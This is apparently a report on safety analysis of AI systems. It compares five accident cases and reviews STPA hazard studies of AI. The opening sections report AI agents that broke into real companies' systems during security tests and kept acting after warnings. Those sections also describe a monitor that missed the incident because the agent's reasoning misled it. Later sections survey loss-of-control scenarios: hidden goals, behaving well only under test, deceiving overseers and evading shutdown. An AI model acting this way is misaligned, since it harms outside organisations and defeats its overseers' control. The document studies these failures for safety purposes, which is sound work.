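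The best evidence against a simple false belief as the explanation comes from replays, in which researchers altered the record of a run and let the model continue from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its most harmful plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When told explicitly that it was on the public internet, it dropped the original plan, but in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to permission. It acted against the real company in 69 per cent of unaltered replays, in 23 per cent when a notice prohibited access, and in none when its instructions prohibited it.

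A reminder about which systems were in scope also soon lost much of its effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 40 per cent three steps later. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it backed away within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training), contextual factors (such as the task and the tools) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a situation). All three occur here. The open connection and the vague task were contextual factors, and misreading the evidence was a cognitive error. The system factors are the least certain. Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in simulations, but it found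 no single root cause.

Anthropic did identify one decision that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and Anthropic released that one, which it now considers a mistake. In any industry, accidents commonly happen because managers accept some loss of safety for a more convenient product.

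One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a record of a model's reasoning and actions, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. In a later test, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning from the record, it flagged about half.

Most of this evidence comes from the company that made the models, and other language models graded many of the results. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to investigate with access to the records and employees.

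### Where the five cases coincide and where they part

In each case, a controller acted on a false model of the process it controlled. The algorithm's scores made some sick patients look healthier than they were. The robotaxi's software registered a side impact, and MCAS registered that the wing was close to stalling. The Post Office's accounts showed missing money, and Claude's instructions described a sealed test. A false process model is one of the ordinary causes considered in STPA, and these cases give no reason to associate it with AI in particular.

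People also failed as a safeguard in all five cases. Too much trust in the software explains the failures of the doctors and some of the Post Office's staff, but not the other three cases. The Lion Air pilots were fighting the software without knowing what it was, Cruise's remote staff connected after the car had started to move, and nobody was watching the Claude tests closely enough to stop them. The SEI's warning about humans in the loop therefore applies well beyond AI, and it should probably include people who have too little time or information.

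The incidents differ most clearly in how far investigators could trace the cause and remove it. A wrong sensor reading and a written rule explain what MCAS did, and Boeing could change the rule. The Horizon bug that repeated a transfer also had a definite cause in the software, although the Post Office resisted looking for one. Anthropic had complete records but still could not say why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. It could only estimate how often a given behaviour would occur under altered conditions. Its repairs also change how often behaviours occur. In simulated tests modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models.

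The health-care algorithm is AI, but its failure came from what people specified. Its developers chose the wrong thing for it to predict, and it predicted that accurately, so investigators could explain the bias and largely remove it. The robotaxi's failure had both sources, because its perception errors were partly learned but its decision to pull over followed a rule. The division is therefore between behaviour that people specified and behaviour that emerged from training, and AI systems can fail in either way.

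Two features of the Claude case have no counterpart in the conventional software. A limit in ordinary code does not weaken after three more steps, and MCAS could not have persuaded a monitor not to raise an alarm. Both would be less surprising in people, because employees forget instructions when absorbed in a task, and the Post Office convinced courts for years that its accounts were sound.

| Layer | Where the cases coincide | Where the AI cases part from the others |
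|---|---|---|
| Loss | Death, injury, and lost liberty, income or data, all of which occur without AI | No difference |
| Hazard | Analysts can describe every hazard without mentioning AI | No difference in kind, but the testers did not foresee the one in the Claude case |
| Violated constraint | Each follows from its hazard, whatever the technology | No difference |
| Unsafe control action | A controller gives a command in the wrong context, or, in the health-care case, withholds one | Only the Claude agents acted on systems that nobody had included in the design |
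| Loss scenario | False process models, missing feedback and doubtful management decisions | Learned errors in the Cruise and Claude cases, with no known root cause in the latter. The health-care case does not differ |

Implementation independence holds only while a system's functions are fixed, and the unforeseen hazard and the unlisted actions are consistent with that limit. Both distinguish the Claude agents from the other two AI systems as much as from the conventional systems.

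The health-care algorithm shows that AI accidents can have the same kinds of causes as other software failures, and the Claude incidents show that some have causes not found in other software. Hand-picked cases, however many, cannot show how common either type is. These five have unusually full records because they caused a scandal or because a company chose to publish, and such accidents may differ from the rest.

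The grid is also a weak comparison. Each cell contains one case, so a difference between Cruise and Boeing could come from comparing taxis with airliners, or a young company with an old one, as easily as from machine learning. Even if the systems did the same job, analysts could hardly code the loss scenarios without knowing which systems used machine learning, because a description of the cause usually reveals it.

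## Hazard analyses of AI systems made before an accident

An investigator who codes a past accident already knows the loss, but an analyst who applies STPA to a new system has to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and which hazards to pursue. The MIT group's study of laboratory data had shown that STPA's terms can be applied, with some difficulty, to a system that handles only information. Since 2024 several teams have tried them on AI, from a statistical alarm for premature babies to coding agents inside an AI company. The changes they had to make to the terms are a clue to where AI differs from other software. If they had to redefine "hazard", for example, that would count against the claim that only unsafe control actions and their causes are specific to AI.

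### A sepsis alarm, an insulin controller and an image generator

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, followed the *STPA Handbook*'s four steps for three systems that use very different kinds of machine learning:

- *A sepsis alarm*, under development in the Netherlands. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to predict sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. A doctor decides what to do about each alarm.
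- *An insulin controller*, under development in Canada for the artificial pancreas. It learns the right doses for each patient through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, and no person approves the injections.
- *Image generators* that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

One of the researchers carried out all three analyses, and the other two reviewed them. The preparation consisted of one meeting and a published paper for the sepsis alarm, monthly meetings over eight months for the insulin controller, and eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generators. These differences in preparation may partly explain the differences between the results.

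The analyses produced 14 losses of three types:

| System | Safety | Performance | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Death or injury of a baby | Lost time; damage to the doctor's reputation | Loss of the patient's privacy |
| Insulin controller | Death or injury of the patient | Lost efficiency; lost money | Less comfort and autonomy for the patient |
| Image generators | None | Lost efficiency, quality and reputation | Lost creativity, diversity and accessibility |

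Only two of the 14 losses are deaths or injuries. The STPA handbook's definition of a loss was already wide enough to include the others, although Rismani and colleagues call the wider range a substantive reinterpretation of STPA's first step. They mainly changed where analysts look for losses, recommending published lists of algorithmic harms, the regulations for the industry in question, and research with the people affected. None of the 14 losses is specific to AI; for example, a cheap library of stock pictures could also make storyboards less diverse.

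Drawing the system boundary was harder. Developers control a model's data and design but have little control over what it learns, so the researchers drew boundaries around activities, such as collecting data, instead of around the model. Image generators were the most difficult case because people can use them for almost anything. "Use of the platform" was too vague for anyone to judge whether a given hazard could be controlled, so the analysis covered only making and publishing a particular output, such as a storyboard. This made the analysis manageable but left out every other use of the software. A general-purpose agent would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

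Some components had no fixed place in the control structure. The sepsis alarm only advises doctors, who are free to ignore it. But if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alarm, the alarm in effect controls them, even though the software is identical. Ordinary software can change roles in the same way. Horizon was supposed to record a branch's accounts, but the Post Office treated its figures as binding.

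The step that identifies unsafe control actions needed very little change. Rismani and colleagues found three common types: malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that does not release the required dose; poor design decisions or misuse, such as setting an image filter too loosely; and poor coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements. These types describe why an action was unsafe, which belongs in the handbook's fourth step, so they don't help much in deciding whether AI systems and other software issue different unsafe commands.

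In the fourth step, the researchers found many familiar causes. For example, developers often train a model on data that another team collected at a different time, and have no way to report problems back to that team. A doctor may also misunderstand an alarm. But the researchers describe one class of loss scenario as unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system's capabilities so that its safeguards are no longer adequate.

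Calling these failures unique to AI is probably too strong. At Moerdijk, the catalyst changed and nobody repeated the safety tests, and the handbook includes control algorithms that become wrong as circumstances change. The insulin controller is the strongest case for a difference, because it can alter its own dosing rule during use without an engineer changing anything. Even this fits an existing STPA category, although an analyst used to fixed software might not think of it.

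### The PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues turned their adaptations into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, or PHASE, for product managers, engineers and others who work on machine learning and may find STPA's vocabulary difficult. It keeps STPA's four steps and adds prompts for each. To limit the size of the analysis, users list no more than ten losses, usually four to six, and start with two to six hazards. The researchers tried PHASE with graduate students and in workshops, and revised it in response to their comments. The revisions should have made it clearer, but they don't show that its users find more hazards.

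The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The losses are justice, privacy, the judge's credibility and the reputation of Northpointe, the company behind the program. The example has three system boundaries, each with its own hazards:

| Boundary | Hazards |
|---|---|
| A judge's use of COMPAS in a trial | The judge misunderstands or misuses the prediction, or misuses the system |
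| Collection of the data | The data are not anonymous, are of poor quality, or leave out some racial groups |
| Development of the model | The model cannot predict reoffending accurately, or its developers do not understand how it makes predictions |

Some of these are not hazards by the handbook's tests. "The model cannot predict reoffending accurately" describes a fault in one component, as "brake failure" does. A better statement of the hazard for the whole court would be "a defendant's sentence rests on a false estimate of risk", which a careless probation officer could cause without any software.

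The choice of boundary explains much of this. When an analyst draws the boundary around the development of a model, the model is the product, and a dangerous state of that system is hard to describe without mentioning the model. PHASE can therefore produce hazards that look specific to AI even when the corresponding hazard for the court is not. Anyone counting hazards from PHASE analyses and comparing them with the SEI's list of 14 would need to check the boundaries first.

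Narrow boundaries do have the practical advantage of showing who could correct a problem. If a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after a sepsis alarm, the cause might be a gap in the data, a badly trained model or the doctor's misunderstanding of the alarm, and a different group is responsible for each. Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit could find the model's accuracy acceptable and still miss a doctor who trusts the alarm too much. This is plausible, and the health-care algorithm is a real case of doctors trusting a model too much, but they base the argument on their diagram rather than on a comparison with an actual audit.

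The researchers acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback represents some human relationships poorly, such as decisions that several people make together. The results also depend on the analyst's values. An analyst who leaves social losses off the list can still complete every step, but anyone who reads the list can see the omission.

### Six scenarios for generative AI

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyses a proposed system that would answer officers' questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. An embedding model turns a question into numbers, a retrieval program uses these to find relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer based on the passages.

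His example of a loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and his example of a hazard is the system returning a wrong answer. Both seem to be one level too low. Returning an answer is an action by the system, so a wrong answer is better described as an unsafe control action. The hazard would be that planners hold false information about an order, and the loss would be the worst-case result, such as soldiers' deaths.

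The analysis lists 17 unsafe control actions. Eight are failures to act, five are actions that should not happen, and four are actions that happen too late. Ten of the 17 mention neither the language model nor the embedding model. These include returning irrelevant records, giving access to unauthorised people and failing to check the output, which could all happen with an ordinary search program. Even "the language model responds too late" has an obvious counterpart in conventional software. The list therefore provides little evidence that generative AI produces new kinds of unsafe control action, though it cannot show how often each occurs.

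Schulker used the list to check which published measures of language models were relevant to the system. Some were not relevant to any loss the system had to prevent. The research literature had no useful measures for the risks to cyber and information security.

Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) work on testing for the US Department of Defense with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, they report that even experts starting from scratch need a lot of time to produce a reasonably complete list of hazards, and that long lists soon become repetitive. They combined STPA with Schulker's analysis, NIST's guidance on generative AI, a MITRE protocol and research on real incidents, and reduced the hazards to six recurring scenarios. The table includes their ratings for an invented system that helps a company's analysts study its competitors. The last column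 shows whether they suggest any tests of the language model alone, such as published benchmarks.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the mission | Tests of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | Yes |
| A user engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | No |
| The system generates unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt | Low | Low | Yes |
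| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | High | High | Yes |
| A user is unable to correct output of unacceptable quality | Low | High | No |
| A user relies too much or too little on the system | Moderate | Moderate | No |

Testers can check the final two scenarios only by watching people use the whole system. This supports the view of Snover and others that tests of a model cannot establish whether a system is safe. The slides suggest tests at several levels for the other four scenarios, because testers do not always have access to the model.

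Only the final two scenarios clearly describe states. The others are closer to events, though most would be easy to rewrite as states. Several also occur without AI. Horizon's false shortfalls were output of unacceptable quality, sub-postmasters often could not correct them, and the Post Office relied on the system too much. Producing offensive or dangerous content in response to a harmless request is more typical of generative AI, because an accounting program doesn't generate free-form text. But the resulting state, in which a person has harmful instructions or false information, could also come from a book.

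### Losing control of an AI system

"Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. STPA looks well suited to this problem because it already treats accidents as failures of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, took the simplest case, in which people control a process that includes an AI. They went through the parts of the control loop and asked how the characteristics of advanced AI might undermine each one. Their main discussion contains 16 loss scenarios:

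| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| How people choose commands | 5 | Safety rules are missing; a company depends on the AI too much to switch it off; the AI acts faster than people can respond |
| People's process model of the AI | 6 | The AI has learned a different goal from the intended one; it behaves well only during tests; people overestimate or underestimate its abilities |
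| The process that includes the AI | 4 | The AI ignores commands that conflict with its own goals, or refuses one because obeying would be dangerous |
| Channels for commands and feedback | 1 | The AI manipulates an identity check so that it can treat its real controller as an impostor |

Some of these scenarios have little to do with AI. Companies come to depend on many technologies, and governments relax safety rules in many industries after a few years without accidents. The scenarios with no clear counterpart in ordinary software involve an AI that has its own model of the people in charge and may hide what it is doing from them. Such an AI may behave better when it works out that it is being tested, which a payroll program does not do.

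Barrett and colleagues point out that people can also deceive their managers, and that analysts have long used STPA for organisations full of people. They think AI deception may still differ from human deception in speed and scale. If so, STPA's categories would cover it, but the safeguards used for employees might not work.

They demonstrated the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. This is weak evidence that others would too, because they wrote the table themselves. They did not compare it with other methods or claim it is the best available. It covers only one simple loop during normal operation, so it omits groups of AI agents, automated controllers that contain AI, and systems that modify their own training. They leave open whether it would apply to an AI far more capable than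 people. They suggest that if nobody could control such a system, trying to draw its control structure might at least persuade the designers not to build it.

It is also unclear which layer loss of control belongs to. Barrett and colleagues report that some writers treat it as a harm in itself, but more writers treat it as something that puts a system into a hazardous state. In their own example, the hazard is a safety constraint that the system does not meet. This is circular, because in STPA the analyst derives the constraint from the hazard.

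Carlucci and colleagues' June 2026 analysis covers a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. They reconstructed a typical developer from public documents, without access to a real one. They list six losses, all to the company: loss of human control over its code and infrastructure, and losses of intellectual property, ethical standards, reputation, revenue and legal compliance. They leave out deaths because they assign them to society, which they treat as a separate, higher-level stakeholder. An analysis of the same agent for a government would presumably start with a very different list.

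The table gives their eight hazards in shortened form. The right-hand column contains invented counterparts that do not need AI.

| | Hazard | Counterpart without AI |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The AI has more permissions than its task requires | A contractor has the passwords to every system in a company |
| H-2 | The company adopts the AI's output without effective independent checks | A bank installs a supplier's update without testing it |
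| H-3 | Only automated components filter the monitoring data before people see it | An alarm system hides every warning that it rates as minor |
| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | A reactor's relief valves are too small |
| H-5 | The AI has a task beyond the limits of its validation | An aircraft is flying in weather that it is not certified for |
| H-6 | The AI works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene | A trading program places orders faster than staff can cancel them |
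| H-7 | The AI influences the criteria, tools or data used to evaluate it | A factory chooses the samples that inspectors will test |
| H-8 | The company cannot safely undo the AI's changes or shut it down | A hospital cannot treat patients without its records system |

Carlucci and colleagues inverted each hazard to get a constraint, as the handbook recommends. Hazard H-4 is "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". Under the corresponding constraint, safeguards "must be calibrated to match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the model at all times. A second constraint requires the company to detect any shortfall and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A third covers recovery after a loss.

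H-4 describes a state. The mismatch may begin when the company installs a more capable model, and it lasts until someone strengthens the safeguards. It is within the company's control, could lead to a loss in the worst case, and is never desirable. The only fault in H-4 is that it names the model, which rewording would fix. The constraint is slightly inexact as an inversion of the hazard, because safeguards that are stronger than necessary do not "match" the model either but would satisfy the constraint. More seriously, the company cannot tell whether it meets the constraint without knowing what the model can do.

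Some of the other hazards are less convincing. H-2 is an action, and the state it produces would be that the company's code contains changes nobody has checked. H-3, H-6 and H-7 concern weaknesses in monitoring and evaluation, which in STPA would normally be reasons a controller fails to act. A stricter analyst might replace all three with a single hazard, such as "a harmful change is in the company's code", and move the details into the loss scenarios. This would not make the hazards more specific to AI, because the counterparts would remain, but it is another reason not to give much weight to the number eight.

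The researchers used one language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another copy of it to group them into 35 types. Most would be familiar to investigators of industrial accidents. For example, a decision takes too long to pass through the organisation, several people each assume that someone else will act, or information is out of date when it arrives. A few could result from what an agent learned in training. It might put finishing its task ahead of an order to stop, try to evade a shutdown as it begins, or get around a restriction.

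In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. Carlucci and colleagues' list of unsafe control actions includes an agent running commands that exceed the scope of its task, which is close to what happened. But that entry is general enough to match many kinds of incident, and it concerns an agent that writes code, not one being tested. The match shows that STPA can lead an analyst to the right type of unsafe control action, but not that an analyst using it would have found the open internet connection.

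The researchers found that STPA needed very little adaptation for this system. They had more difficulty with another established method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Unlike STPA, this method assumes that technology behaves much more consistently than people do, and the researchers had to drop that assumption for an AI agent.

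### Time, expertise and long lists

A hazard analysis that nobody has time to do prevents no accidents. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed 11 practitioners for about half an hour each and received nine early responses to a survey. They report five initial findings:

- Few tools support hazard analysis.
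- Existing processes fit badly with modern software development.
- Machine-learning systems, which do not always behave the same way, pose problems of their own.
- Company culture affects how much support the work receives.
- Competition leaves little time for it.

Only the third is about AI, and the other four could apply to almost any software company. Martelaro and colleagues also note that regulation, more than safety science, generally determines which methods an industry uses, so developers of unregulated products have less reason to start using them. The study had so few participants that it can identify problems but not show how common they are. It also predates the wide use of AI agents, whose actions are much harder to list.

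The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues consulted liked that STPA starts from harm and can represent complicated systems. But the researchers expect only companies willing to pay for the work to use it. In one of their loss scenarios for the image generators, a responsible AI specialist does not have time to review the data before launch. The same shortage of time could prevent the company from doing the analysis that would reveal the problem.

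Hong and colleagues report similar findings from earlier research, in which STPA seemed useful but too slow for rapid development and too dependent on expertise that developers often lack. They propose using language models for some of the work. Their example is an app that recommends walking trails, loosely based on an existing service. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to identify 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The team then merged the hazards into 50. Generating hazards for all 145 losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

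Some of the results were useful. The team identified a hazard it might not otherwise have thought of, which was that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. The later steps also showed that the team had added a dashboard to monitor the app but had not made anyone responsible for looking at it.

Other results suggest that the model produced more losses and hazards than were needed. PHASE would allow at most ten losses, but the model listed 145, including "lack of personalization", which few people would call unacceptable in a walking app. One of its 50 hazards is that the system has no central dashboard, which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. The team then designed controls for three hazards, which concerned personalisation, monitoring and users' ability to withdraw consent. They did not choose the hazard about dangerous trails,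 although it is the only one of the four that could easily kill someone.

Language models therefore help people start a hazard analysis but make the problem of long lists worse. Carlucci and colleagues found their 250 loss scenarios far too detailed to use directly. They also warn that a model's suggestions can influence which scenarios people consider, and that nobody should treat the resulting list as complete. A team could use a model to generate hazards and then choose between them itself, but it would still need to know which hazards the model had missed, and neither study measured this.

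### Agreement between teams

Carlucci and colleagues consider it normal for different analysts using the method to identify different hazards for the same system. The SEI's drone exercise gives some idea of how large those differences might be. The two teams' losses matched, and every hazard except a drone that nobody can control had a counterpart on the other team's list.

The two lists agree closely despite their different wording. This suggests that STPA's first step can give similar results when different teams do it, at least for a system with a clear purpose. Drones that guard a base can crash, miss an intruder or leak information, and most engineers would probably think of these hazards without STPA. Two teams might agree much less about COMPAS, where people dispute what a just outcome is. Walsh and colleagues also do not explain in their slides how the teams were kept apart, so discussion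 between them may have contributed to the agreement. Two teams can also agree because both have missed the same thing.

### A comparison at a fertiliser plant

To test whether a method finds real problems, the organisers need a system whose problems they know but the analysts don't. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is the usual method in the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if each condition differed from what the designers intended, for example if a pipe had no flow.

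The system removed carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant and had both automated and human controls. A HAZOP team analysed it before the plant opened and produced 436 actions, mostly about matters such as alarms, automatic safety devices and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was that the HAZOP had not identified the need to shut off the seal gas supply when another unit, the methanator, tripped. A separate team then applied STPA to the same system without knowing about the fire, using only the general design information available before the plant opened. Both teams included people with more than a decade of experience in their method.

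Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves. Leveson reports that they differed mainly in what the HAZOP had failed to consider adequately, despite its expert team and several reviews. This is evidence that a long and careful HAZOP can miss an important requirement, and it fits her view that requirements cause most software-related losses.

However, the comparison favored STPA because it started from an accident that the HAZOP was already known to have missed, so HAZOP could at best match STPA on the most important question. Keeping the STPA team unaware of the fire did not remove this bias. A fair test would also include accidents that STPA had missed, or use plants chosen without regard to either method's record. The study also covers only one plant.

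Other comparisons may have the opposite bias. Leveson notes that they often set experienced HAZOP teams against people new to STPA, and that many use very simple systems.

Leveson created STPA, and most of the people who have evaluated it for AI also have a stake in the result. The SEI recommends STPA to its audiences, and Rismani and colleagues wrote the guideline that they assess. They also compared STPA on text-to-image models with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists the ways each part can fail. They found STPA more structured and better at identifying hazards that arise from how a company organises its work. But the same research group used both methods and judged the results, so its expectations could have influenced both the analyses and the judgments.

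None of these AI studies gave one system to independent teams using different methods, as the fertiliser-plant study did. Such a comparison would need a case that nobody had published. The health-care algorithm would be unsuitable because its faults are well documented. Even if the teams received only the original design documents, most specialists in AI safety already know that cost was a poor measure of need, and any language model they used could supply the same answer.
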